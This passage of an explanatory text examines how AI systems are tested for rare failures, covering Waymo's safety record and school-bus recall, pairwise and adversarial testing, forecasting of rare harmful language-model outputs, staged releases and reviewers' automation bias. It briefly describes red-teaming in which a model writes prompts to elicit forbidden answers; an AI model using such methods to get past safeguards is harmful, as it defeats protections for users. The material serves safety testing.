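Few AI systems have to meet a standard this strict. Butler and Finelli also found an exception for software that receives inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. If the software receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. A program that scores loan applications is closer to this case than a flight computer is. But someone still has to check whether each answer was right. Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than producing the answer.

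### What 271 million driverless miles show

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the rule of three to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars had no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

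That minimum assumes the cars kill nobody. If their death rate were similar to that of human drivers, the company would need to record about 96 deaths to measure it to within 20 per cent. This would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to test for those. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before release.

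At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Its figures imply about 180 crashes with an injury, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. They also imply about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

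These are the company's own comparisons, and the human benchmark leaves out freeways and includes little or no snow. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

The evidence is therefore strong for injuries but still limited for deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum. Waymo's published comparison puts deaths and serious injuries in one category. Its total also combines miles driven by different versions of the software, while the rule of three applies to a system that doesn't change. Waymo gathered all this evidence after it had removed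 the driver from the car.

A system that performs well on average can also fail repeatedly in one situation. US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars breaking this rule, and that schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 and said that its software fix had reached every affected car by mid-November. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had counted happened after the mid-November date Waymo gave.

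The inquiry does not mean that the fix failed. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo says it has improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. Waymo's cars could have this failure and still have such a good safety record because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone does not add to a count of crashes.

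Freeway construction zones were another such case, along with school buses. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past signs closing a ramp. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that the recall covered nearly 4,000 vehicles.

### Why nobody can test every combination

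The defect that led to the school bus recall could cause a car to slow down or stop for a bus and then drive past it. A test that ended when the car stopped would have recorded a pass. Failures like this require several conditions at once, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of conditions. If a tester describes a road scene with ten features, such as the weather, the light and the type of road, and each feature has five possible values, there are $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, possible scenes. Testing them all at one second each would take 113 days, and an eleventh feature would increase that to about a year and a half.

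Testers can reduce the work by including every pair of values in at least one test. Only one or two conditions are needed to trigger many ordinary software faults, so this catches a good share of them. Ten features form 45 pairs, and each pair of features can take 25 pairs of values, so there are 1,125 pairs of values to cover. A single test covers 45 of them, and 50 well-chosen tests can cover them all.

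A smaller example shows what gets lost. With three yes-or-no features, four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Night | Rain | Worker directing traffic by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

The four tests cover every combination of yes and no for any two columns, but none has a worker directing traffic on a rainy night. If the car recognises the worker's signals in rain alone and in darkness alone, but not in both together, it passes all four tests.

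The larger example has 15,000 combinations of three values. Each test covers 120 of them, so 50 tests cover at most 6,000 and leave at least 60 per cent untested. Covering them all takes at least 125 tests, and covering every combination of four values takes at least 625.

Pairwise tests can also miss faults in an AI model because the model may fail on a pair of values only some of the time. In a suite of 50 tests, each pair appears twice on average. If the model fails on a pair one time in ten, two tests will miss the fault 81 per cent of the time. The tests also give common and uncommon scenes equal weight, so passing them all does not show how often the model would fail in real use. Finally, the tests combine only the features that the tester lists, so no combination will include "stop arm extended" if nobody lists it.

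### Why coverage of a neural network misleads

Programmers have long measured how much of a program their tests run, because a test cannot expose a fault in a line it never runs. Researchers applied the idea to neural networks, which consist of many simple units that respond to an input with varying strength. Neuron coverage is the share of units that respond above some level in at least one test. A low score was supposed to show testers which parts of the network still needed attention.

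The coverage score proved a poor guide because a network's behaviour comes from the pattern across many units, whereas a line of code carries out one instruction. Suppose a network has two units, one that responds to low sun and one that responds to a red light. One photograph of each brings coverage to 100 per cent, yet the network may still misread a red light with the sun behind it. Measuring combinations of units would make the numbers explode again, this time with millions of units rather than ten features.

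A tester can also raise the score with inputs that no user would send, such as visual noise, which may activate units that ordinary photographs do not. Those inputs may reveal nothing about the situations the system will meet. A high score therefore isn't a reason to stop testing, and trying to raise it may take effort away from more realistic tests.

### Searching for failures on purpose

Random tests rarely trigger rare failures, so testers also search for them deliberately. In an adversarial search, software makes small changes to an ordinary input and measures how close each version comes to making the system fail. It keeps the most dangerous version and repeats the process. In a driving simulator, the measure could be the smallest distance between the car and a child who steps into the road. The car might miss the child by four metres in the first scene, by two after the software moves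 a parked van, and by half a metre after it also lowers the sun. When the software then makes the child slightly faster, the car hits the child. For language models, a second model often writes prompts intended to draw out a forbidden answer.

The tester has to know in advance what counts as a failure, how to measure closeness to it, and which changes to allow. If the simulator has no school buses, the search will never find a failure that involves one.

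Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that the search may produce failures so rare that they would never occur in practice, and that it can miss likelier ones if it changes the wrong part of the input or gets stuck. Finding a failure proves that it is possible but does not show how often it will happen. If the search finds nothing, the rule of three does not apply, because the inputs were not sampled from real use.

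### Changes that should not matter

Judging each answer is often the slowest part of testing. Metamorphic tests remove the need for this by comparing a system's answers with each other. The tester changes something in an input that should make no difference and checks whether the output stays the same. For example, a car should brake for a pedestrian whatever the colour of the pedestrian's coat. Karvonen and Marks used the same idea when they gave hiring models pairs of CVs with different names. The tester doesn't need to know whether the candidate deserves an interview, so any CV can serve as a test, including an unusual one from live use.

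The tester must know which changes should make no difference, which is harder than it sounds. In the clothing store question from Wang and colleagues, exchanging a hijab for a baseball cap changes the right answer. A metamorphic test also passes a system that is wrong in the same way both times. For example, a car that drives past a stopped school bus in both dry weather and rain would pass because its behavior is consistent.

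### Testing rare situations more often than they occur

If testers already know that a situation is risky, they can include it far more often than it occurs in real life and correct for this afterwards. The method is called importance sampling. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$ in real use and $g(x)$ its probability in the tests. The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\,F_i$$

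where $F_i$ is 1 if test $i$ fails and 0 if it passes. A failure in a situation that the tests include too often counts for less.

Suppose a robotaxi meets a stopped school bus on one trip in 10,000. The tester simulates 1,000 trips and puts a bus in half of them. The car passes the bus illegally on 10 of those 500 trips, and nothing goes wrong on the other 500. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 10 × 0.0002/1,000, which is two failures per million trips. If buses appeared at their natural frequency, the tester would have to simulate half a million trips on average to see one failure.

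The estimate depends on the assumed frequency of buses. If one trip in 1,000 meets a bus, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. The method also reveals little about dangers the tester did not think of. The 500 test trips without a bus had no failures, but by the rule of three, a failure rate as high as 0.6 per cent is still plausible for such trips, which is 3,000 times the estimate for buses.

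### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Rare failures can also escape a test suite because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 10,000 attempts, a test that sends the request once will almost certainly record a refusal. The probability of compliance is still informative, and Jones and colleagues used such probabilities to forecast how a model would behave over many more prompts than they had tested.

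They first estimate, for each prompt in a sample, the probability $p$ that the model's answer shows the behaviour they are worried about. They call this the elicitation probability. They then convert each one to a score

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

which spreads out the very small probabilities. Next they take the ten prompts with the highest scores. According to a branch of statistics that deals with extremes, the scores at the top of many distributions follow a straight line:

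$$\ln(\text{share of prompts that score above } \psi) = a\psi + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten prompts and extend the line. For the worst prompt in $n$, the share is $1/n$, so its forecast score is $\psi_n = -(\ln n + b)/a$. Reversing the conversion gives the forecast probability, $p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$.

With invented numbers, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these are $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds:

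| Number of prompts | Exponent | Probability for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 1.7% |

A team that ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably see no failures. From the forecast, the team would learn that at least one prompt in 100,000 would probably cause a failure about once in 60 attempts.

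Risk can also build up when no single prompt is especially likely to produce the behaviour. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing it, the probability that at least one does is 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined risk.

To check the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They used a small set of prompts to forecast the worst result in a large set, then compared the forecast with the actual result. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the models and sample sizes they tried, 72 per cent were.

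A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 per cent counts as accurate if the true figure is anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they make a model look safer than it is. This happened 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without generating any text. But a model can word the same instructions in many other ways. In a smaller test, the researchers generated at least 100 answers to each prompt and searched them for a telltale keyword. In this test, the method correctly predicted, three times out of four, whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

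The method needs a description of the behaviour, a way to recognise it and a sample of prompts that resembles future use. It also assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data. Because the line is fitted to ten prompts, one odd result can tilt it. Jones and colleagues forecast to at most about a thousand times the size of their sample, while popular models answer billions of prompts a day. They also did not test what happens when users change their behaviour, as people trying to break a model's safeguards will. Still, the forecasts give a developer an early warning of failures that do not appear in a test run.

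### Letting users meet the system gradually

A fault that nobody has described can be discovered only in use, so developers try to limit how many people encounter it at first. In a staged release, they give the new version to a small share of users and expand that share only if nothing serious goes wrong.

The first stage of a gradual release has to last long enough to reveal rare faults. Suppose a fault affects one use in 100,000, and the full release will get a million uses a day. With 1 per cent of users, there are 10,000 uses a day, so the chance of seeing the fault on the first day is under 10 per cent. After 30 days the chance is 95 per cent, and about three people will have encountered the fault. If the team had released the version to everyone, about 300 people would have encountered it in the same period.

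A staged release works only if the first users resemble the later ones. A robotaxi service that opened in July, when schools are closed, could run for weeks without meeting a stopped school bus. Unlike the field tests that Amsterdam ran before launch, a staged release also has no natural end, and a team under pressure to expand can treat two weeks without incidents as proof that the system is ready.

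Somebody also has to notice the fault. Automatic monitoring can count refusals, crashes or sudden changes in the answers, but only if someone has chosen what to count. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during live use, to forecast how long a model can keep running at low risk. Reading a random sample of records can reveal unexpected problems, but by the rule of three, a reviewer who reads 300 conversations a day and finds nothing wrong has shown only that the day's failure rate was probably below 1 per cent. It makes sense to add cases more likely to contain a problem, such as complaints and conversations that users abandoned.

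Outsiders can report faults that the developer wasn't measuring. US rules require companies like Waymo to report crashes to the regulator, even those with minor damage, but this doesn't cover passing a stopped school bus without a collision. The first federal investigation followed a video from Atlanta of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus while children were getting off. School officials supplied records of other violations.

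Once a fault is on record, developers can write a permanent test for it, vary the details and check that each repair holds. But by then, people have already been exposed to the fault. In one incident that Austin's schools documented, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

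## How reviewers come to trust a passing test too much

A person who reviews an AI system before release can catch some faults that its automated tests miss, but may look less carefully after just seeing every test pass. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated result instead of checking for oneself.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because no alarm sounded. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong automated signal even though other information contradicts it. A false pass resembles both, because the green tick looks to the reviewer like a signal that the system is sound, but it means only that no check raised an alarm.

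### Eighty students in a flight simulator

Much of the early evidence comes from aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment she ran with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick and published in a journal in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened 100 times over the eight flights.

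Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to press. The researchers warned them that the aid could make mistakes but said the map and gauges were always right. The aid gave no alert for six events, and for another six it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
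| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid improved the students' overall score by five points, but more than half of the errors they still made fell on the 12 events where the aid failed. Students without the aid almost never missed the six events that it would not have reported.

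The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated it, guessing on average that it announced 81 per cent of events when the true figure was 94 per cent. Professional pilots showed a similar gap between opinion and behaviour in a simulated flight described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, though they later wrote that this warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, add that pilots often "remembered" seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. A company therefore learns little by asking its reviewers whether they trust the tests too much.

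### Why people stop checking

Aviation Today gives several explanations, partly from an interview with Skitka. People prefer to save effort, and reading an announcement is easier than watching four gauges. They also work less hard and feel less responsible when they share a task with a group, and they may treat the computer as another member of the group. They may also defer to a computer as they would to an expert.

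The students' answers fit some of this. Those who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, as did those who believed it made them more accurate. These are only correlations, and a student who had relied on the aid might have given either answer afterwards to explain why.

Workload is another plausible cause, since a busy person has more reason to delegate, but the experiment supports this less than one might expect. Students with the aid found the task just as difficult as the others did, reported the same effort, and followed the moving target no better, so any attention they withdrew from the gauges did not visibly improve the rest of their work. However, the experiment didn't vary the workload, so it can't show how a reviewer with ten releases waiting would behave.

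### When the software calls a cancer normal

A radiologist who reads a scan that software has already marked "normal" is in much the same position as a reviewer who has seen a test pass. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer. The radiologists read the full set four times, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI results the first time. In the later sessions, they saw results that they believed came from real AI programs but that one of the researchers had made up. Twelve of these results were wrong: four cancers were labelled "normal" and eight healthy patients "abnormal".

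The researchers also varied how they presented the results. In some sessions they said the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in one they said they would delete it. In the last session, a box marked the suspicious area on each "abnormal" X-ray.

| | No AI | AI result kept | AI result deleted | AI result kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers, where the AI wrongly said "normal" | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
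| Needless follow-ups, where the AI wrongly said "abnormal" | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

So a wrong "normal" made radiologists miss cancers that they almost always caught on their own. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the analysis covers only five radiologists and four such cancers. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 33.0 per cent runs from 21.5 to 46.9. The session with boxes always came last, so some of its advantage may come from practice with the same X-rays. The radiologists also co-wrote the paper.

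A mammography study using real software found a similar result. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten experienced readers from the UK's breast screening programme examine 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with it. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The readers' median detection rate for those cancers fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second in these images when using AI.

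The same readers did better on the software's false alarms. They correctly cleared 21 per cent of those healthy patients without AI and 39 per cent with it. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the researchers concluded that readers can dismiss a false alarm, and they advised vendors to concentrate on reducing missed cancers. When the software marks a spot, the reader can examine it and perhaps reject it. A passing test is more like a scan on which the software marks nothing, because it gives the reviewer nothing particular to examine.

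Experience offers some protection, but how much varies between studies. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. According to the review, wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers, false alarms strongly affected novices, while very experienced readers called the same share of scans unremarkable with or without AI.

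### Doctors who consult a language model

Software for reading scans gives a short verdict, but a language model also gives reasons, which might help a doctor spot a mistake or might make the mistake more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that researchers in Pakistan ran in summer 2025 with 44 doctors, who had each completed 20 hours of training in using and criticising AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

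Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, while doctors with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 points. Nobody had to read the recommendations, so the doctors chose to rely on them. But part of the gap may come from the loss of good advice on three cases, and because the trial had no group without AI, it cannot show how many of those cases the doctors would have got right alone.

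In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded each doctor's own answer before showing a language model's, so they could separate gains in accuracy from false reliance. Forty-six doctors in dermatology answered 16 questions each. After seeing the model's answer and its sources, they judged whether each source supported that answer and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, with doctors correcting 110 wrong answers and abandoning 23 right ones.

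What they did depended heavily on the sources:

| | At least one source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor held firm | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues point out that the doctors resisted wrong advice about two-thirds of the time overall, so they were not deferring blindly. They failed mostly when the wrong answer came with apparent evidence. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and nobody assigned the sources at random. A doctor who had already begun to doubt an answer may have read the model's source more generously. Still, the result is a warning about test reports, which also present a verdict alongside charts, sample outputs and other material that looks like support.

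In the Pakistani trial and the mammogram study, the researchers deliberately included far more errors than a good tool would normally make, so doctors may behave differently in everyday use. One trial in ordinary care, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign of the problem. It compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with the notes of those who did not. A classifier could tell the two sets apart little better than chance, which suggests that the doctors weren't routinely copying the chatbot. But this doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

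### When a test makes releases less safe

The flight simulator's aid did more good than harm overall. Whether a test does so depends on how much it catches and how far the reviewer relaxes. Let $f$ be the share of releases with a serious fault, $t$ the share of those faults that the test catches, and $r$ the share of the remaining faults that the reviewer catches. If the team repairs everything that either of them finds, the share of releases that ship with a serious fault is

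$$s = f\,(1-t)(1-r)$$

Suppose one release in ten has a serious fault and a reviewer working alone catches half of these faults. Suppose also that seeing a passing test result can lower the reviewer's catch rate to 20 per cent.

| Test catches | Reviewer catches, of the rest | Releases that ship faulty |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 50% | 5.0% |
| 60% | 50% (alert) | 2.0% |
| 60% | 20% (relaxed) | 3.2% |
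| 30% | 50% (alert) | 3.5% |
| 30% | 20% (relaxed) | 5.6% |

With the better test, the relaxed reviewer wastes 1.2 of the 3 percentage points that the test could have gained. With the weaker test, the team would be safer if it had no test at all. The break-even point comes from setting the result equal to the 5.0 per cent without a test. If $r_0$ is the reviewer's catch rate alone and $r_1$ the rate after a pass, the test must catch at least

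$$t = 1 - \frac{1-r_0}{1-r_1} = 1 - \frac{0.5}{0.8} = 37.5\%$$

The fall in the reviewer's catch rate from 50 to 20 per cent is an assumption, and it is steeper than the mammogram readers' fall from 71 to 39 per cent. If the reviewer's rate fell in the same proportion as theirs, it would drop to about 27 per cent. With the weaker test, 5.1 per cent of releases would then ship faulty, practically the same as with no test.

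In this example, a test that catches more than half the faults can't raise the total number of faulty releases that ship, even if the reviewer stops looking. But it can change who bears the risk. With the better test, 4 releases in 100 have a fault that the test cannot detect, and all 4 would ship if the reviewer stopped looking. A reviewer working without a test would let 2 of them through, and the relaxed reviewer lets through 3.2. If those faults mostly affect a small group or speakers of a dialect missing from the test data, the test has made the product safer on average but less safe for those people.

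Reviewers can reasonably relax a little after a pass, because it is evidence that a release is sound. If the better test never fails a sound release, then of every 94 releases that pass, 4 have a serious fault. The risk has fallen from 10 per cent to about 4.3, and a reviewer with limited time could sensibly spend more of it elsewhere. After the weaker test the risk is still 7.2 per cent, but a reviewer who sees only "pass" cannot tell which of these risks applies.

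The formula also assumes that the reviewer is as good at finding faults the test misses as at finding faults in general. That is probably optimistic, since a fault that nobody thought to test for may not occur to the reviewer either.

### How far this applies to people who read test results

There is little direct evidence about people who review AI tests. The closest studies look at how developers use tools to examine those systems. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists use two tools that show how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. They observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197, using problems that commonly arise when people build and evaluate models. According to *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), the data scientists often misused the tools and trusted the output too much.

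These were specialists, so expertise in machine learning evidently doesn't prevent over-trust. But a chart that explains a model takes some interpretation, unlike a pass or a fail, and a user can trust it too much simply by misunderstanding it. The study therefore provides little evidence about how a clear verdict affects later checking, and none about toolkits that calculate fairness measures.

Code review would be a good place to test this, because programmers routinely read a colleague's proposed change next to a list of automated checks with green ticks. A researcher could give two groups of reviewers the same faulty changes, show the ticks to only one group, and count the faults each group finds. Without such an experiment, any figure for how much a green tick lowers the share of faults a reviewer finds is a guess, including the 20 per cent above.

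The effect may be larger or smaller for reviewers than it was in the cockpit. It may be larger because the students could check the aid by glancing at gauges that were always right. Someone who reviews a language model has no such gauge and might need days to repeat a test by hand. The effect may be smaller because a reviewer can stop and think, while the students had seconds to react. An engineer who wrote some of the tests may also know their gaps well.

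### An experiment with a discriminatory adviser

The European Commission's research centre ran a much larger experiment on people whom the law might rely on to stop discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which applicant in each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked an applicant who had done many sums or repaid a lot.

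About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored sex and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told both AI groups which kind they had, and this label served as a fairness test result. They also warned the group with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

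People followed the AI's advice equally often whether it was the fair AI or the generic one. Professionals who worked without AI favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led to discrimination against women and Italians.

Yet Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a computer's advice, rather than automation bias. Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They would have earned more by following either AI every time. Their own preferences for certain applicants also influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one.

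So reviewers can rely too little on an automated result and still reproduce its bias. The payments may partly explain this, because the generic AI predicted more accurately and nobody lost money by discriminating. A manager who faced a lawsuit might have taken the warning more seriously.

### Distrust of good results

A reviewer who ignores sound results also does harm. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those who could not, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access got little of the benefit the model could have given them, though they may have asked it poor questions rather than distrusted good answers. Doctors in *Agentic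 AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) trusted some wrong outputs and rejected some right ones, so the same people can make both errors.

Tests that often fail sound releases invite this kind of distrust. Suppose the test in the example catches 60 per cent of serious faults but also fails 20 per cent of sound releases. Of 100 releases, it correctly fails 6 and wrongly fails 18, so three out of four fails are false alarms. If a tired reviewer then approves half of all failed releases without investigating, 3 faulty releases ship even though the test caught them. Another 2 ship because both the test and the reviewer missed them. In total, 5 per cent of releases ship with a serious fault, the same as without a test.

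A remedy that only makes reviewers more suspicious could do as much damage as it prevents. A team needs reviewers to look harder where the test is weak and accept its result where it is strong.

### Which remedies work

The evidence is disappointing for one common proposal, which is to have reviewers form their own judgement before they see the test result, since nobody can defer to a result they haven't seen. The dermatologists recorded their answers first and still abandoned 15 of 23 right answers when the model's wrong answer seemed to have a source behind it. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, compared clinicians who used AI for a first opinion with others who used it for a second opinion. Those who saw the AI first scored 3 points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial measured overall accuracy, so it might have missed a benefit of judging first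 in the cases where the AI was wrong. Judging first at least leaves a record, so a team can count how often reviewers drop a correct objection.

Training has had mixed results. In a second flight experiment with 144 students, Skitka compared three kinds of instruction. Students told that they could check the aid followed an average of 3.84 of its 6 wrong instructions. Those told that they must check it followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. Those taught about automation bias, including both kinds of error, followed 2.59. None of the training reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid was silent, the error that most resembles trusting a false pass. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse with flawed advice, but the study had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the training helped.

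In the same experiment, adding the word "Verify" to every instruction did not help, and neither did adding a second crew member. A company that requires two people to approve each release may therefore gain less than it expects, especially if both look at the same passing test results. The students' second crew member had arithmetic to do as well as monitoring, perhaps much like a colleague who has to fit approving a release around other work.

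The effect of accountability seems to depend on whether people feel accountable rather than on what an organisation imposes. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots answerable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people feel more accountable. Record-keeping can also make decisions worse. The radiologists ordered more needless follow-ups when they believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, presumably because disagreeing with it on the record felt risky. A reviewer could feel the same risk in blocking a release after every test has passed.

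The most encouraging evidence is for telling people how reliable a result is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 trained doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained serious errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic-light colour based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

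The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The traffic light probably accounted for much of the combined effect, because it could point to the particular recommendations that were wrong. The equivalent in a test report would be a note next to each pass stating which groups, languages and situations the test included, how many cases of each, and what it left out. This would direct the reviewer's attention to the gaps. Nobody has shown that reviewers of AI systems would read such a note, and they might skip a long list of exclusions.

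A team can also measure how often its reviewers catch faults by secretly adding a known fault to some releases that have passed their tests and counting how many the reviewers find. It can then replace the assumptions in the formula with its own figures. The flight experiments, the chest X-ray study and the Pakistani trial used planted errors in a similar way to measure automation bias, but they did not test whether regular planting also keeps reviewers alert.

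Measuring reviewers' catch rate well takes a fair number of planted faults. If a reviewer finds 10 of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 27 to 73 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50 to 20 per cent at the usual significance level, a team would need about 36 faulty releases with the test results visible and another 36 with them hidden. The faults must also be ones that the tests miss, and someone has to make sure that none reaches users.

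### Human oversight as a legal duty

European law relies on people to catch some of the errors machines make. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this oversight as a way to prevent and reduce risks to fundamental rights.

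Article 14 of the EU AI Act refers to automation bias by name. Providers must design a high-risk system so that its overseers can stay aware of the tendency to rely too readily on its output, particularly when it gives information or recommendations for a human decision. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override the output. The article is mainly about people who watch a system in use, but someone who decides on a release from test results faces the same temptation to trust them too readily.

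Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal. Skitka's most successful training gave students roughly that, and they followed a third fewer wrong instructions but did not miss fewer events. Article 14 sets no minimum share of faults that overseers must catch. A company could warn its staff about automation bias, give them an override button and still not know whether they ever find a fault.

In its summary of the experiment with the 1,411 professionals, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone does not prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the decisions that people and AI make together, including the overrides, since an override can introduce bias as well as remove it. They also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI and feedback on whether their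 decisions had been right. The interviewees said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair if the two conflicted.

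## What happens when passing the test becomes the goal

Developers have more control over a test result than reviewers do, because they can keep changing a system until it passes. The danger is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure becomes a worse guide to what it was meant to measure once people aim for it. A school's exam results may reflect its teaching fairly well until its funding depends on them and teachers start drilling pupils for the exam. Wright and colleagues (2024) note in *Null Compliance* that measurements used for decisions are especially unreliable close to the threshold that decides the outcome.

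In fairness testing, this can happen without any dishonesty. A team only has to try several models and keep the one with the best result.

### Keeping the best of 20 models

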